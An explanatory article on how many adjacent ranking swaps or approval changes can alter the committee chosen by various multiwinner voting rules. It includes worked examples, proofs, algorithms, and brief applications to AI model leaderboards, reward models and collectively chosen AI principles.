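# How many ranking swaps would change a committee, a reward model or a set of AI principles

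## What does it mean to count the swaps that would change a chosen set?

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of voting rules, which turn many people's preferences into one decision. Its best-known subject is the election with a single winner, but many decisions involve choosing a set of fixed size from a longer list, such as a parliament, a shortlist, a product range or a list of funded grants. Voting theorists treat all of these as multiwinner elections. When voters rank the options, one way to measure how close such an election came to a different result is to take the smallest change a voter can make to a ranking and find the fewest such changes that would have altered the chosen set.

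*Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2017) introduces the question with the example of a research-funding agency. The agency asks experts to rank project proposals, then uses a fixed procedure to choose k projects to fund from the rankings. One expert later realises that they ranked proposal A just above proposal B when B should have been higher. Swapping the two may change nothing, or A may lose its place, or B may gain one. Under some procedures, the swap may even give the agency an entirely different list. The agency would like to know how many such swaps it would take to change its list, and if the number is too small, it might invite more experts.

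### Rankings, swaps and distance

In this literature, an election consists of m candidates and n voters, each of whom ranks all the candidates without ties. The candidates can be people or things, such as the proposals in the agency's case. In an example from *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026), the members of a department choose guidelines for a code. A committee is any set of k candidates. A committee-selection rule (most papers write "multiwinner rule") takes the election and k and returns the winning committee, or several committees if they tie.

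An adjacent swap exchanges two candidates that are next to each other in one voter's ranking. *Swap Bribery* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2009) calls it the natural "atomic" operation on a vote, because it reverses the voter's preference between those two candidates and leaves every other pair unchanged. Exchanging two candidates that are further apart reverses more pairs. If a voter with the ranking A > B > C > D exchanges A and C, the voter also reverses the order of A and B and of B and C, so the exchange takes three adjacent swaps.

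The swap distance between two rankings is the fewest adjacent swaps that turn one into the other. From A > B > C > D to B > D > A > C the distance is three: swap A with B, then C with D, then A with D. The distance also equals the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently, which here are A and B, A and D, and C and D. Elkind and colleagues prove that the two counts always agree. Each adjacent swap reorders only one pair, so there must be at least as many swaps as wrongly ordered pairs. That many swaps are also enough. If every adjacent pair were in the right order, the whole ranking would be too, so while any wrong pair remains, some adjacent pair is wrong. Swapping that pair removes one wrong pair and creates none.

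Four candidates form six pairs, so two rankings of them are at most six swaps apart, and only a complete reversal needs all six. With m candidates the maximum is m(m − 1)/2. To compare whole elections, *On Elections with Robust Winners* (Shiryaev, Yu and Elkind, 2013) adds up the distances between each voter's two rankings.

### The voting rules

The number of swaps needed to change a result depends on the selection rule. For example, suppose five experts rank four proposals and an agency can fund two.

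| Expert | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A > B > C > D |
| 3 | A > B > D > C |
| 4 | C > B > D > A |
| 5 | C > D > B > A |

Bredereck and colleagues study six of the rules below, all of which take rankings as input. Here, pos(c) is the position of candidate c in a ranking, with 1 at the top.

- SNTV, the single non-transferable vote, gives a candidate one point for each voter who puts it first and elects the k candidates with the most points. A scores 3 and C scores 2, while B and D score nothing. The agency funds A and C.
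- Bloc gives a point for each voter who puts the candidate among the top k. The scores are 3 for A, 4 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D, and the agency funds A and B.
- k-Borda gives m − pos(c) points per voter, which with four candidates means 3, 2, 1 and 0. A and B have 9 each, C has 8 and D has 4. Again A and B win, but only just.
- k-Copeland compares the candidates two at a time. A candidate's score is the number of rivals that a majority of voters rank below it, plus a fixed fraction α (between 0 and 1) for each rival with which it ties. With five voters no pair can tie. A beats all three rivals, B beats two, C beats one and D beats none, so A and B win.
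- Chamberlin–Courant scores whole committees. Each voter gives a committee S the Borda points of the voter's favourite member of S, so that the score is $\sum_v \max_{c \in S}(m - \mathrm{pos}_v(c))$. As *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections* (2026) puts it, the rule elects the committee "as a unit". With A and C in the committee every expert has a first choice in it, for the full 15 points. No other pair gets more than 12.
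- STV, the single transferable vote, works in rounds with a quota of $q = \lfloor n/(k+1) \rfloor + 1$ voters, here 2. If at least q voters rank some candidate first, the rule elects that candidate and takes q of those voters out of the count. If no candidate reaches the quota, the rule eliminates the one with the fewest first places. Either way the candidate disappears from the remaining rankings and the next round begins. A and C both reach the quota and win.

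In approval voting, voters mark the candidates they find acceptable instead of ranking them. The score of a committee S is the total number of approvals its members receive, $\sum_{c \in S} \mathrm{app}(c)$, where app(c) is the number of voters who approve c. If every voter approved exactly the top k candidates in a ranking, this would be Bloc. Approvals are unordered, so there are no adjacent candidates to swap. *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek, 2026) therefore counts approvals that are added, removed or moved from one candidate to another.

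The five experts' rankings thus produce two different funding lists, depending on the rule. SNTV, Chamberlin–Courant and STV select C, the favourite of a minority of two experts, while Bloc, k-Borda and k-Copeland select B instead, which no expert ranks first or last. Neither list is a mistake. The question of robustness arises only after the agency has chosen a rule.

### Robustness radius, margin of victory and robustness level

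The robustness radius of an election, under a given rule and committee size k, is the smallest number of adjacent swaps in the voters' rankings that can change the set of winning committees. The swaps can be spread over the voters in any way. The radius is a worst-case number, so a radius of 5 means that at least one set of five swaps would change the result, but five random swaps might well not.

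| Rule | Funded | Radius | Swaps that change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNTV | A, C | 1 | Expert 4 moves B above C: {A, B} ties with {A, C} |
| Bloc | A, B | 1 | Expert 1 moves C above B: {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C} tie |
| k-Borda | A, B | 1 | Expert 1 moves C above B: {A, C} wins |
| k-Copeland | A, B | 1 | Expert 1 moves C above B: {A, C} wins |
| Chamberlin–Courant | A, C | 2 | Experts 1 and 2 each move B above A: {B, C} wins |
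| STV | A, C | 1 | Expert 4 moves B above C: {A, B} wins |

Chamberlin–Courant is the only rule here whose chosen committee no single swap can change. That committee leads by three points, and one swap changes one voter's score for each committee by at most one point, so it can narrow the lead by at most two.

*Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules* (Xia, 2012) defines the margin of victory as the smallest number of ballots that must be altered to change the set of winners, with no limit on how much each ballot changes. Under Chamberlin–Courant, the agency's margin is 1 and its radius is 2. If expert 5 moves B from third place to first, the committee {A, B} rises from 12 points to 14 and {A, C}, which had won alone, falls from 15 to 14, so the two tie. This takes two swaps on one ballot. The two swaps in the table also change the result, but they alter two ballots.

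The two numbers still constrain each other, whatever the rule, provided both use the same idea of a changed result. Call the radius r and the margin M. Take r swaps that change the result. They touch at most r ballots, and altering those ballots in that way changes the result, so M is at most r. Now take M ballots whose alteration changes the result. Each of those voters can get from the old ranking to the new one in at most m(m − 1)/2 swaps, so M times that many swaps are certainly enough. Hence

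$$M \;\le\; r \;\le\; M \cdot \frac{m(m-1)}{2}.$$

With two candidates, the factor on the right is 1 and the two measures are equal. The factor rises to 6 with four candidates and 190 with twenty, so for a twenty-candidate election with a margin of ten ballots, the inequality allows a radius anywhere from 10 to 1,900. The bound is often tighter for a particular rule. SNTV counts only the top choice on each ballot, so the only change that matters is moving a different candidate to the top. That takes at most m − 1 swaps, which lowers the factor for twenty candidates from 190 to 19. In general, though, the margin of victory is a poor guide to how many small errors a result can withstand.

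Whether to count swaps or ballots depends on the kind of error that is a concern. Shiryaev and colleagues think swaps are the better unit when voters are unsure of their own order or make a mistake writing it down, since a voter who mixes up two similar options is unlikely to put a favourite last. Ballots are the better unit when a faulty machine may have recorded any ranking at all.

The robustness level describes a rule rather than an election, and measures how much one swap can change the winning committee. For elections with m candidates and committees of size k, Bredereck and colleagues define it as the smallest ℓ such that, for every election, every single swap and every committee W that won before the swap, some committee that wins afterwards shares at least k − ℓ members with W. If the level is 1, one swap never forces out more than one member, and if it is k, there is some election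 in which one swap replaces everybody.

A good level does not imply a large radius, or vice versa. k-Borda has level 1, which guarantees that a single swap costs at most one proposal its funding, but one swap is enough to change its list in the agency's election. Chamberlin–Courant has level k, the worst possible, yet it is the only one of the six rules whose list survives any single swap in this election. The level is useful for choosing a rule before the votes come in, and the radius for deciding whether to trust the list afterward.

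### Why a new tie counts as a change

Under SNTV, the swap by expert 4 lowers C to one first place and raises B to one, so {A, B} and {A, C} tie. This counts as a change under the definition of the radius, because there are now two winning committees instead of one. If only an outright replacement counted, it would take two swaps, because expert 1 would also have to move B above A, leaving A and B with two first places each and C with one.

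There is a fair case for counting a new tie as a change. Once two committees tie, the votes no longer determine who gets the money. The agency has to use something else, such as a lottery, a chairperson's decision or alphabetical order, so it can no longer claim that its experts chose C. Counting ties also keeps the definition independent of the tie-breaking method, which differs from place to place. An odd consequence is that breaking an existing tie also counts as a change, even if the committee that remains is the one the agency had already announced.

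The robustness level is less sensitive to ties than the radius. Suppose expert 3 swaps C and D. Under k-Borda, C then has 9 points, the same as A and B, so three committees tie. This counts as a changed result for the radius but not for the level, because {A, B} is still among the winners.

Descriptions of the radius also differ by one, sometimes within a single paper. The abstract of Shiryaev and colleagues describes it as the largest number of errors that leave the outcome intact, but their formal definition is the smallest number of swaps after which the candidate is no longer the sole winner, which is one more. Bredereck and colleagues use the smallest number that changes the result, so a radius of 2 means that no single swap can change it. For elections that are tied from the start, Shiryaev and colleagues set the radius to 0 because there is no sole winner, whereas Bredereck and colleagues'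 committee version still requires at least one swap.

### Where the measures came from

Counting the ballots that would have to change to alter a result grew out of election audits. Many US jurisdictions check their voting machines after an election by drawing some electronic votes at random and comparing them with the paper records. The larger the margin of victory, the fewer votes officials have to check before they can trust the outcome. The margin is easy to find under plurality voting, where each voter names one candidate and the one with the most votes wins. Xia gives it as half the gap between the top two candidates. If the leader has 60 votes and the runner-up has 40, they tie when ten of the leader's voters switch to the runner-up.

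Instant-runoff voting, the single-winner form of STV, is harder because altering a ballot can change which candidate is eliminated early, and therefore where other people's votes transfer. Magrino, Rivest and Shen (2011), in *Computing the Margin of Victory in IRV Elections*, and Cary (2011), in *Estimating the Margin of Victory for Instant-Runoff Voting*, addressed this problem at the same workshop. Xia then studied a wide range of single-winner rules, and Sarwate, Checkoway and Shacham (2013), in *Risk-limiting Audits for Nonplurality Elections*, used a general notion of the margin to develop audit procedures for several of them.

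The swap count comes from research on bribery in elections. Elkind and colleagues asked whether someone with a given budget could make a favoured candidate win by paying voters to swap adjacent candidates in their rankings, with each swap having its own price. They pointed out that the same mathematics describes a lawful campaign that spends its money on persuasion. To study errors in the rankings, Shiryaev and colleagues set every price to one and asked whether a given number of swaps could stop the current winner from winning alone. Bredereck and colleagues extended this approach from single winners to committees in 2017 and published a journal version in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2021.

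### Three uses in artificial intelligence

None of these definitions refers to AI, but AI developers also collect many people's judgements and turn them into one decision. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that such decisions recur throughout the development of a system and that social choice theory can describe them. One case is the ranking of AI models. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare two models' answers to the same prompt, and a statistical procedure, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each AI model a score such that the chance of winning a comparison depends on the difference in scores. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, test whether the set of the top k models stays the same when a small fraction of the comparisons is removed.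 Another case is the reward model, which developers train on human comparisons to score an AI system's answers and then use to train or steer the system. The natural unit here is the label flip, which reverses one recorded judgement about which of two options is better. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flips growing shares of the labels and measures how the scores change. A label flip reverses one pair, as an adjacent swap does, but the labels need not fit together into a ranking. The case closest to the funding agency's is the choice of principles for a constitution, a written set of principles that developers use to train or guide a model's behaviour. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, let members of the public vote on what a constitution should contain. According to *C3AI* (2025), the researchers used the votes to select guidelines, grouped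 and rewrote these by hand as principles, and trained a model on the result.

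## How much of the committee can a single swap replace?

Depending on the standard rule used, a single swap can replace either at most one committee member or as many as all k. Bredereck and colleagues found a robustness level of 1 for SNTV, Bloc, k-Borda and k-Copeland, and of k for Chamberlin–Courant and STV. The only rules with levels in between are hybrids built for the purpose.

### Why adding up points limits the damage

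The four level-1 rules all score each candidate separately and elect the k highest scorers. Suppose a voter ranks x just above y and then swaps them. Under k-Borda, x loses a point and y gains one. Under SNTV the same happens if the two were in first and second place, and under Bloc if they were in places k and k + 1; otherwise no score changes. Under k-Copeland the swap affects only the head-to-head contest between x and y, because the voter still orders every other pair the same way. So under all four rules, x's score never rises, y's never falls, and no other candidate's score changes.

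That is enough to prove that at most one member has to be replaced. Let W be a committee that won before the swap, and let W′ be one of the committees that win afterwards, chosen to keep as many members of W as possible. Suppose W′ drops two or more members of W. At least one of them, w, is not x, and at least one of the newcomers who replaced them, d, is not y. Before the swap, w scored at least as much as d, since otherwise replacing w with d would have improved W. The swap did not lower w's score or raise d's, so w still scores at least as much as d. Replacing d with w in W′ therefore gives a committee with at least as many points as W′. This committee also wins and keeps one more member of W, which contradicts the choice of W′.

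The level is also at least 1. In the agency's election, a single swap moved B's funding to C under either k-Borda or k-Copeland, and similar elections are easy to find for the other two rules.

The proof uses two properties of these rules: a candidate's score does not depend on who else is on the committee, and a swap changes only two scores, raising one and lowering the other. Chamberlin–Courant lacks the first property.

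### A swap that replaces all three members

Suppose five voters elect three of six candidates by Chamberlin–Courant. Counting dissatisfaction is easier here than counting points. A voter's dissatisfaction is 0 if their first choice is on the committee, 1 if their highest-ranked committee member is their second choice, and so on. With six candidates, a voter's Borda points are 5 minus this number, so the committee with the most points has the least total dissatisfaction.

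| Voter | Ranking | {x, b1, b2} | {y, a1, a2} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x > y > a1 > a2 > b1 > b2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | a1 > x > a2 > b1 > b2 > y | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | b1 > y > a1 > a2 > b2 > x | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | a2 > x > a1 > b1 > b2 > y | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | b2 > y > a1 > a2 > b1 > x | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 2 | 3 |

Every committee has a total dissatisfaction of at least 2. The five voters have five different first choices, so a committee of three leaves at least two voters without theirs, and each of them has a dissatisfaction of at least 1. The total is exactly 2 only if all three members are somebody's first choice, which rules out y, and the two remaining voters both have their second choice on the committee. The second choices are x for voters 2 and 4 and y for the rest, so the remaining voters must be 2 and 4. The only winning committee is therefore x, b1 and b2.

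Now voter 1 swaps x and y. The dissatisfaction of {x, b1, b2} rises to 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 3, and that of {y, a1, a2} falls to 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. The previous paragraph's argument applies with the roles of x and y reversed, so {y, a1, a2} is now the only winner, and the single swap has replaced all three committee members.

The example follows the construction Bredereck and colleagues use to prove level k for this rule, and it extends to any committee size. For a committee of size k, there are k − 1 candidates of type a and k − 1 of type b. Each a is the first choice of one voter, who puts x second, and each b is the first choice of one voter, who puts y second. One more voter, voter 1, puts x and y on top. By the same counting, x wins together with all the b's before the swap, and y wins together with all the a's after it.

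Whether a candidate is elected here depends on who else is on the committee. With x on the committee, voters 2 and 4 already have their second choice, so the other seats do more good if they go to b1 and b2, whose supporters don't benefit from x. With y, the reverse is true. Replacing x with y therefore removes the reason for electing b1 and b2, even though no voter has changed their mind about either.

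Under 3-Borda (k-Borda with three seats), the same swap has much less effect. A first place earns 5 points and a last place earns none.

| Candidate | Points from voters 1 to 5 | Total | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 3 + 5 + 3 + 3 + 3 | 17 | 17 |
| a2 | 2 + 3 + 2 + 5 + 2 | 14 | 14 |
| x | 5 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 0 | 13 | 12 |
| y | 4 + 0 + 4 + 0 + 4 | 12 | 13 |
| b1 | 1 + 2 + 5 + 2 + 1 | 11 | 11 |
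| b2 | 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 5 | 8 | 8 |

The 3-Borda committee changes from {a1, a2, x} to {a1, a2, y}, which Chamberlin–Courant also elects after the swap. 3-Borda replaces only one member, while Chamberlin–Courant replaces all three. Before the swap, the 3-Borda committee left voters 3 and 5 with nobody better than their third choice. Its total dissatisfaction was 4, twice that of {x, b1, b2}, the committee Chamberlin–Courant elected.

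### Eliminations, majorities and hybrids

STV eliminates candidates in rounds instead of scoring committees. It is vulnerable to changes in the order of eliminations, since one early change can redirect votes in every later round. Suppose eleven voters fill two seats from four candidates, c1, c2, d1 and d2.

| Voters | First and second choice |
|---|---|
| 2 | d1 > c1 |
| 1 | d1 > c2 |
| 1 | c1 > d1 |
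| 1 | c1 > d2 |
| 3 | c2 first |
| 3 | d2 first |

The quota is ⌊11/3⌋ + 1 = 4 and nobody reaches it, so STV eliminates c1, who has only two first places. One of c1's votes goes to d1 and the other to d2, which brings both to four, and {d1, d2} wins. If one of the two voters in the top row swaps d1 and c1, d1 has only two first places instead. STV then eliminates d1, the votes go to c1 and c2, and {c1, c2} wins. Bredereck and colleagues show that STV has level k in general.

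The same is true of a family of rules based on majority comparisons. A committee is weakly Gehrlein-stable if every member beats or ties every outsider head to head. A weakly stable rule elects such a committee whenever there is one. Take two groups of three candidates, F = {f1, f2, f3} and G = {g1, g2, g3}, and six voters. Three voters rank all of F above all of G, and the other three do the opposite, so every contest between the groups is a 3–3 tie. Within F the voters rotate the order (f1 > f2 > f3, then f2 > f3 > f1, then f3 > f1 > f2), so f1 beats f2, f2 beats f3 and f3 beats f1. They do the same within G. A committee of three that mixes the groups includes only part of each cycle, so some outsider beats one of its members. F and G are therefore the only weakly stable committees of that size.

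One voter's ranking is f1 > f2 > f3 > g1 > g2 > g3. If this voter swaps f3 and g1, then g1 beats f3 by four votes to two, which makes F unstable and leaves G as the only stable committee. If the rule had chosen G to begin with, the mirror-image swap would leave F as the only stable committee. The construction needs a cycle in each group, so it works only with at least three seats. k-Copeland also relies on head-to-head contests, but it turns them into separate scores and puts no condition on the committee as a whole, so its level stays at 1.

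Hybrid rules achieve the levels between 1 and k by filling some seats with a level-1 rule and the rest with Chamberlin–Courant. If Chamberlin–Courant fills ℓ seats, a swap can replace at most one member chosen by the level-1 rule and all ℓ of the others, so the level is ℓ + 1. A council that wanted a diverse committee but could not tolerate a complete turnover could use such a rule, although the two groups of members would be chosen on quite different grounds.

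### A low level makes winners easy to find

The rules also differ in how hard it is to find a winner. Under k-Borda, one adds up the points and takes the top k candidates. Under Chamberlin–Courant the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the election). For rules that elect the committees with the highest score, where the score of any one committee is easy to compute, Bredereck and colleagues prove that a winning committee can be found in polynomial time if the level stays below some fixed number however large the committee.

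The proof starts from an election with the same m candidates and the same number of voters, n, in which the winning committee is obvious. If all voters submit the same ranking, for instance, the top k candidates win under the usual scoring rules. The proof then changes this election into the real one, one adjacent swap at a time. Each voter's ranking needs at most m(m − 1)/2 swaps, so the whole change takes at most n·m(m − 1)/2.

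At every step the algorithm has a committee W that wins the current election. After the next swap W may no longer win, but if the level is 1, some new winner differs from W in at most one member. The algorithm therefore scores W and the k(m − k) committees that differ from it in exactly one member, and keeps the one with the best score. This committee wins the new election because at least one of the committees scored is a winner. After the last swap, the algorithm has a winner of the real election.

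With 100 candidates, 100 voters and ten seats, there are about 17 trillion possible committees. The walk takes at most 495,000 steps and checks 901 committees at each, or about 446 million in all. There are easier ways to compute k-Borda, but the argument works for any level-1 rule of this kind, whatever its scores. For level 2 or 3, the neighbourhood is larger but still manageable. For level k, it consists of every committee, so the walk saves no work. In the example with six candidates, the walk would arrive at the last swap with {x, b1, b2} and search its neighbours, none of which wins.

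The theorem's contrapositive explains part of the pattern. Chamberlin–Courant scores are easy to compute but its winners are hard to find, so its level cannot stay below a fixed number unless P = NP, that is, unless all those other problems have polynomial-time algorithms. Faliszewski and colleagues note that this does not prove the level is k, since a level that grew slowly with committee size would also be consistent with the theorem. Proving that one swap can replace the whole committee requires an explicit election. The theorem's converse is false, because STV can be run quickly with a fixed way to break ties, yet its level is still k.

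### Approval ballots

For approval ballots, Faliszewski and colleagues determined the level separately for adding, removing and moving an approval, under seven rules.

AV is plain approval voting. Satisfaction approval voting (SAV) gives each voter one point to divide equally among the candidates they approve. The approval version of Chamberlin–Courant (CC) gives a committee one point for every voter who approves at least one member. Proportional approval voting (PAV) gives 1 point for a voter's first approved member, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. GreedyCC and GreedyPAV use the same scores but build the committee one candidate at a time, always adding the one that raises the score most. In Phragmén's rule, voters receive money at a constant rate. As soon as a candidate's supporters together hold one unit, they buy that candidate a seat and their balances return to zero.

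| Rule | Add an approval | Remove an approval | Move an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SAV | k | k | 1 |
| CC and PAV | k | k | k |
| GreedyCC and GreedyPAV | k | k | k |
| Phragmén | k | k | k |

AV satisfies both conditions of the exchange argument, whichever change the voter makes. SAV is the exception, even though it also adds up separate scores and is just as easy to compute. Suppose there are three seats and two voters, one who approves a1, a2 and a3 and another who approves b1, b2 and b3. Every candidate has 1/3 of a point, and {b1, b2, b3} is among the tied winners. If the second voter also approves a1, that voter's point is split among four candidates instead of three. The three b's drop to 1/4, a1 rises to 7/12, a2 and a3 stay at 1/3, and {a1, a2, a3} wins alone. This can also happen without an initial tie. If a third voter approves the three b's and twenty other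 candidates, the b's start with a lead of 1/23 of a point, and the same added approval still replaces all of them.

When a voter moves an approval from one candidate to another, they approve as many candidates as before, so each approval keeps its value. Only those two candidates' scores change, and the level is 1 again.

One election shows level k for both CC and PAV. It has k candidates of type a and k of type b. For every pair of an a and a b, there is one voter who approves exactly those two. Besides these paired voters, one last voter approves only b1. Each paired voter approves exactly one b, so the committee of all the b's scores k² + 1 points. A committee with b1 and some a scores less, because at least one paired voter approves two of its members and the second approval is worth less than a full point. A committee without b1 scores at most k², because each candidate has k approvals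 from the paired voters and the last voter adds nothing. So the b's win alone. If the last voter moves the approval from b1 to a1, the a's win alone by symmetry. Under AV, the second approval would be worth a full point, so mixed committees that include b1 would tie with the b's, and the move would force out at most one member.

The greedy rules and Phragmén's rule treat the same election in much the same way. Once a1 has the extra approval, it comes first. Its supporters include one supporter of every b, and these voters now count for less under the greedy rules or have spent their money under Phragmén's. The other a's have lost no supporters this way, so they take the remaining seats. These rules settle ties by a fixed order, but for GreedyCC the result does not depend on that order. In *Robustness of Greedy Approval Rules*, Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek (2022) let every committee win that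 could win under some way of breaking the ties, and GreedyCC's level was still k.

### Is fragility a fault?

A rule that elects the same k candidates however people vote is perfectly robust (level 0), but *Robust Committee Voting, or The Other Side of Representation* (Kehne, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Sornat, 2025) points out that it guarantees no fairness. A rule's level therefore has to be weighed against its purpose. The fragile rules here are largely those meant to give diverse or proportional representation.

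An example from Sinay and Gonen (2026), in *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting*, shows how proportionality can be lost under AV. Ten voters elect five of nine candidates. Six of them approve c5 to c9. Voter 1 approves c1 and c3, voter 2 approves c2 and c3, and voters 3 and 4 approve only c4. AV elects c5 to c9, leaving four of the ten voters without a candidate they approve. CC can give every voter an approved candidate with c3, c4 and c5. The last two seats then don't affect its score, and alphabetical tie-breaking gives them to c1 and c2, so the majority of six gets only one of the five seats. PAV, which also has level k, elects c3, c4 and three of the majority's candidates, a result most people would call roughly proportional.

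Under Chamberlin–Courant with rankings, a swap that replaces the whole committee makes little difference to the voters as a group. One swap can narrow a lead by at most two points, so the new committee was at most two points behind the old one before the swap. In the example with six candidates, it was one point behind, with 22 against 23. The change matters more to the candidates if they are people or organisations with something at stake. Kehne and colleagues mention blockchain validators, whose pay depends on election, and non-profit groups that propose projects for a city budget. An applicant who loses a grant because one expert hesitated between two other proposals has a fair complaint, even if the new list is just as good.

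Much of this fragility comes from recomputing the single best committee after every change, which randomized rules can avoid. Kehne and colleagues construct rules that draw the committee at random from those that meet a proportionality standard. When one voter changes their ballot, the probability of any outcome shifts by order k³/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is small when the number of voters, n, is much larger than k³.

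However, some sensitivity is unavoidable if a rule must satisfy justified representation, which means that when n/k voters approve the same candidate, at least one of them gets an approved member. With 1,000 voters and ten seats, the threshold is 100. Suppose eleven candidates have 90 supporters each, with no overlap, and the last ten voters approve nobody. Because there are only ten seats, at least one of the eleven has a chance of at most 10/11 of winning one. If the last ten voters approve that candidate one after another, the chance must reach 1, so at least one of these approvals must raise it by 1/110 or more. Kehne and colleagues prove a general lower bound of order k/n for the effect of a single approval, which is far smaller than the loss of a whole committee.

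A rule can also keep its last committee until that committee stops being proportional. For a version of PAV that does this, Kehne and colleagues show that at least on the order of n/(k² log k) single-voter changes must occur before any replacement. A variant that improves the committee step by step needs to exchange only one member at a time, but under it a candidate can lose a seat by gaining an approval. Because the result depends on the previous committee, two cities with identical votes may end up with different committees. It is harder to keep the rule unchanged and choose, among the committees that win the new election, the one closest to the old. In *Multiwinner Temporal Voting with Aversion to Change*, Zech, Boehmer and colleagues prove that finding this committee is easy for AV and computationally hard for every other Thiele rule. Thiele rules, which include CC and PAV, score a voter's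 first, second and third approved member and so on by fixed weights.

The link between representation and fragility also has exceptions. SAV is similar to AV but has level k for adding and removing approvals. The weakly stable rules also have level k, although they follow majorities. SNTV has level 1, yet it gave the agency's minority of two experts their favourite proposal.

The robustness level is also a coarse measure. Sinay and Gonen study voters who leave a safe candidate off the ballot to give more weight to the others, and they propose a family of rules between PAV and AV that makes this riskier. A voter's j-th approved member is worth d/(j + d − 1) points, which is PAV for d = 1 and approaches AV as d grows. With 100 voters and ten seats, leaving a safe candidate off is guaranteed never to be safe under PAV for a voter who knows at most 8 other ballots. The guarantee covers 14 ballots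 with d = 2 and 33 with d = 10, but the size a group needs to be sure of representation grows in proportion to d. The robustness level stays at k even with d = 1,000, when the rule is almost AV. The second approved member is worth d/(d + 1), which is always less than 1, so the swap in the election with the paired voters still replaces the whole committee.

The level also doesn't measure how often a large change happens. A single election can be enough to establish it, and the elections in these proofs have two disjoint committees almost exactly tied. In simulations with 100 candidates, 100 voters and ten seats, Faliszewski and colleagues added and removed approvals at random. AV, which has level 1, reacted so similarly to GreedyPAV and Phragmén's rule, which have level k, that their curves were often hard to tell apart. Only GreedyCC clearly differed from the rest.

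## How is the smallest number of swaps found for a given election?

Under k-Borda, a short calculation gives the smallest number of swaps that would change the result of any election. Under Chamberlin–Courant and STV, even determining whether a single swap would change the result is NP-hard.

### Catching up under k-Borda

Suppose k-Borda elects a single committee W. The result changes only if some non-member *p* ends up with at least as many points as some member *a*. Replacing *a* with *p* then gives a committee at least as good as W, so W no longer wins alone. The radius is therefore the fewest swaps that let any non-member catch up with any member, and the search can take one pair at a time. Let g be *a*'s points minus *p*'s.

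A swap changes the gap only if it moves *a* or *p*. Moving *p* up past a third candidate gives *p* a point, and moving *a* down past a third candidate takes a point from *a*. Either way the gap closes by one. If *a* is directly above *p*, swapping the two does both at once and closes the gap by two. So if t useful swaps include s of these passings, they close t + s points, and *p* catches up when

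$$t + s \ge g.$$

There can't be more passings than swaps, so *p* needs at least g/2 swaps. On the other hand, g swaps are always enough, because every useful swap closes at least one point and there is always another one to make: as long as *a* is ahead on points, some voter ranks *a* above *p*, and *p* can move up in that vote. The smallest gap is the one at the committee's boundary, between the last candidate elected and the first one left out. If g is that gap, the radius r satisfies

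$$\lceil g/2 \rceil \;\le\; r \;\le\; g.$$

(If g is zero, several committees tie from the start, and a single swap that breaks the tie changes the result.)

Where the radius falls in this range depends on how close together the voters rank the two candidates. In a vote with d candidates between *a* and *p*, a passing takes d + 1 swaps and closes d + 2 points. The swaps on the way close a point each, so none goes to waste, and all that matters is how many passings the swaps can pay for. Shiryaev and colleagues therefore take the votes that rank *a* above *p*, sort them by d, and work through them from the smallest d upward. If the sorted values are d₁, d₂ and so on, the first s passings cost

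$$D_s = \sum_{i=1}^{s} (d_i + 1)$$

swaps, and any swaps left over close one point each. The cost for the pair is the smallest t for which t, plus the number of passings that t swaps can pay for, reaches g.

Shiryaev and colleagues considered elections with a single winner. For committees, Bredereck and colleagues run a similar greedy search for every pair of a member and a non-member, of which there are only k(m − k). The pair with the smallest gap doesn't always need the fewest swaps. A pair 40 points apart may need 36 swaps if the voters rank the two far from each other, while a pair 50 points apart needs only 25 if 25 voters rank them next to each other. But once the search has found a pair that needs 25 swaps, it can skip every pair with a gap of 50 or more.

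### An election with 100 voters

Suppose 100 voters rank ten candidates, and the last candidate elected, *a*, is 40 points ahead of the first one left out, *p*. The radius is then at least 20 and at most 40. The table shows how many swaps *p* needs to catch up in three elections with this gap.

| Votes that rank *a* above *p* | Passings | Swaps | Points closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 20 have *a* directly above *p* | 20 | 20 | 40 |
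| 10 have *a* directly above *p*, the rest have two candidates in between | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| All have *a* first and *p* last | 4 | 36 | 40 |

In the first election the radius is exactly 20, because no pair needs fewer swaps than half the smallest gap. The last row is the worst possible case for this pair. With ten candidates, *a* is never more than nine places above *p*, so nine swaps are always enough for *p* to pass *a*, and the upper limit is 36 rather than 40.

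Each voter orders 45 pairs of candidates, so the 100 rankings contain 4,500 ordered pairs. Reversing 20 of them, or 0.44%, is enough to produce a tie in the first election, and a 21st swap would give *p* the seat outright.

Altering whole ballots takes far fewer changes. If a voter ranks *a* first and *p* last, exchanging the two takes *a* from 9 points to 0 and *p* from 0 to 9, which closes the gap by 18 points. Two ballots can therefore close at most 36 of the 40 points, so the margin of victory is at least 3. It is at most 4 because any voter who ranks *a* above *p* closes at least 10 points by moving *p* to the top and *a* to the bottom, and a gap of 40 guarantees at least 14 such voters. The margin is therefore 3 or 4 in all three elections, while the number of swaps ranges from 20 to 36.

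If an auditor fears a faulty scanner or a few forged ballots, four bad ballots are enough to put the result in doubt, regardless of the other 96. If the concern is mixed-up candidates, it would take at least 20 such mistakes, and the greedy search shows where to look for them. In the first election, the auditor could ask the voters who ranked *a* directly above *p* about that pair. Random errors at a rate of 0.44% would not typically overturn the result, because most of them would affect other candidates.

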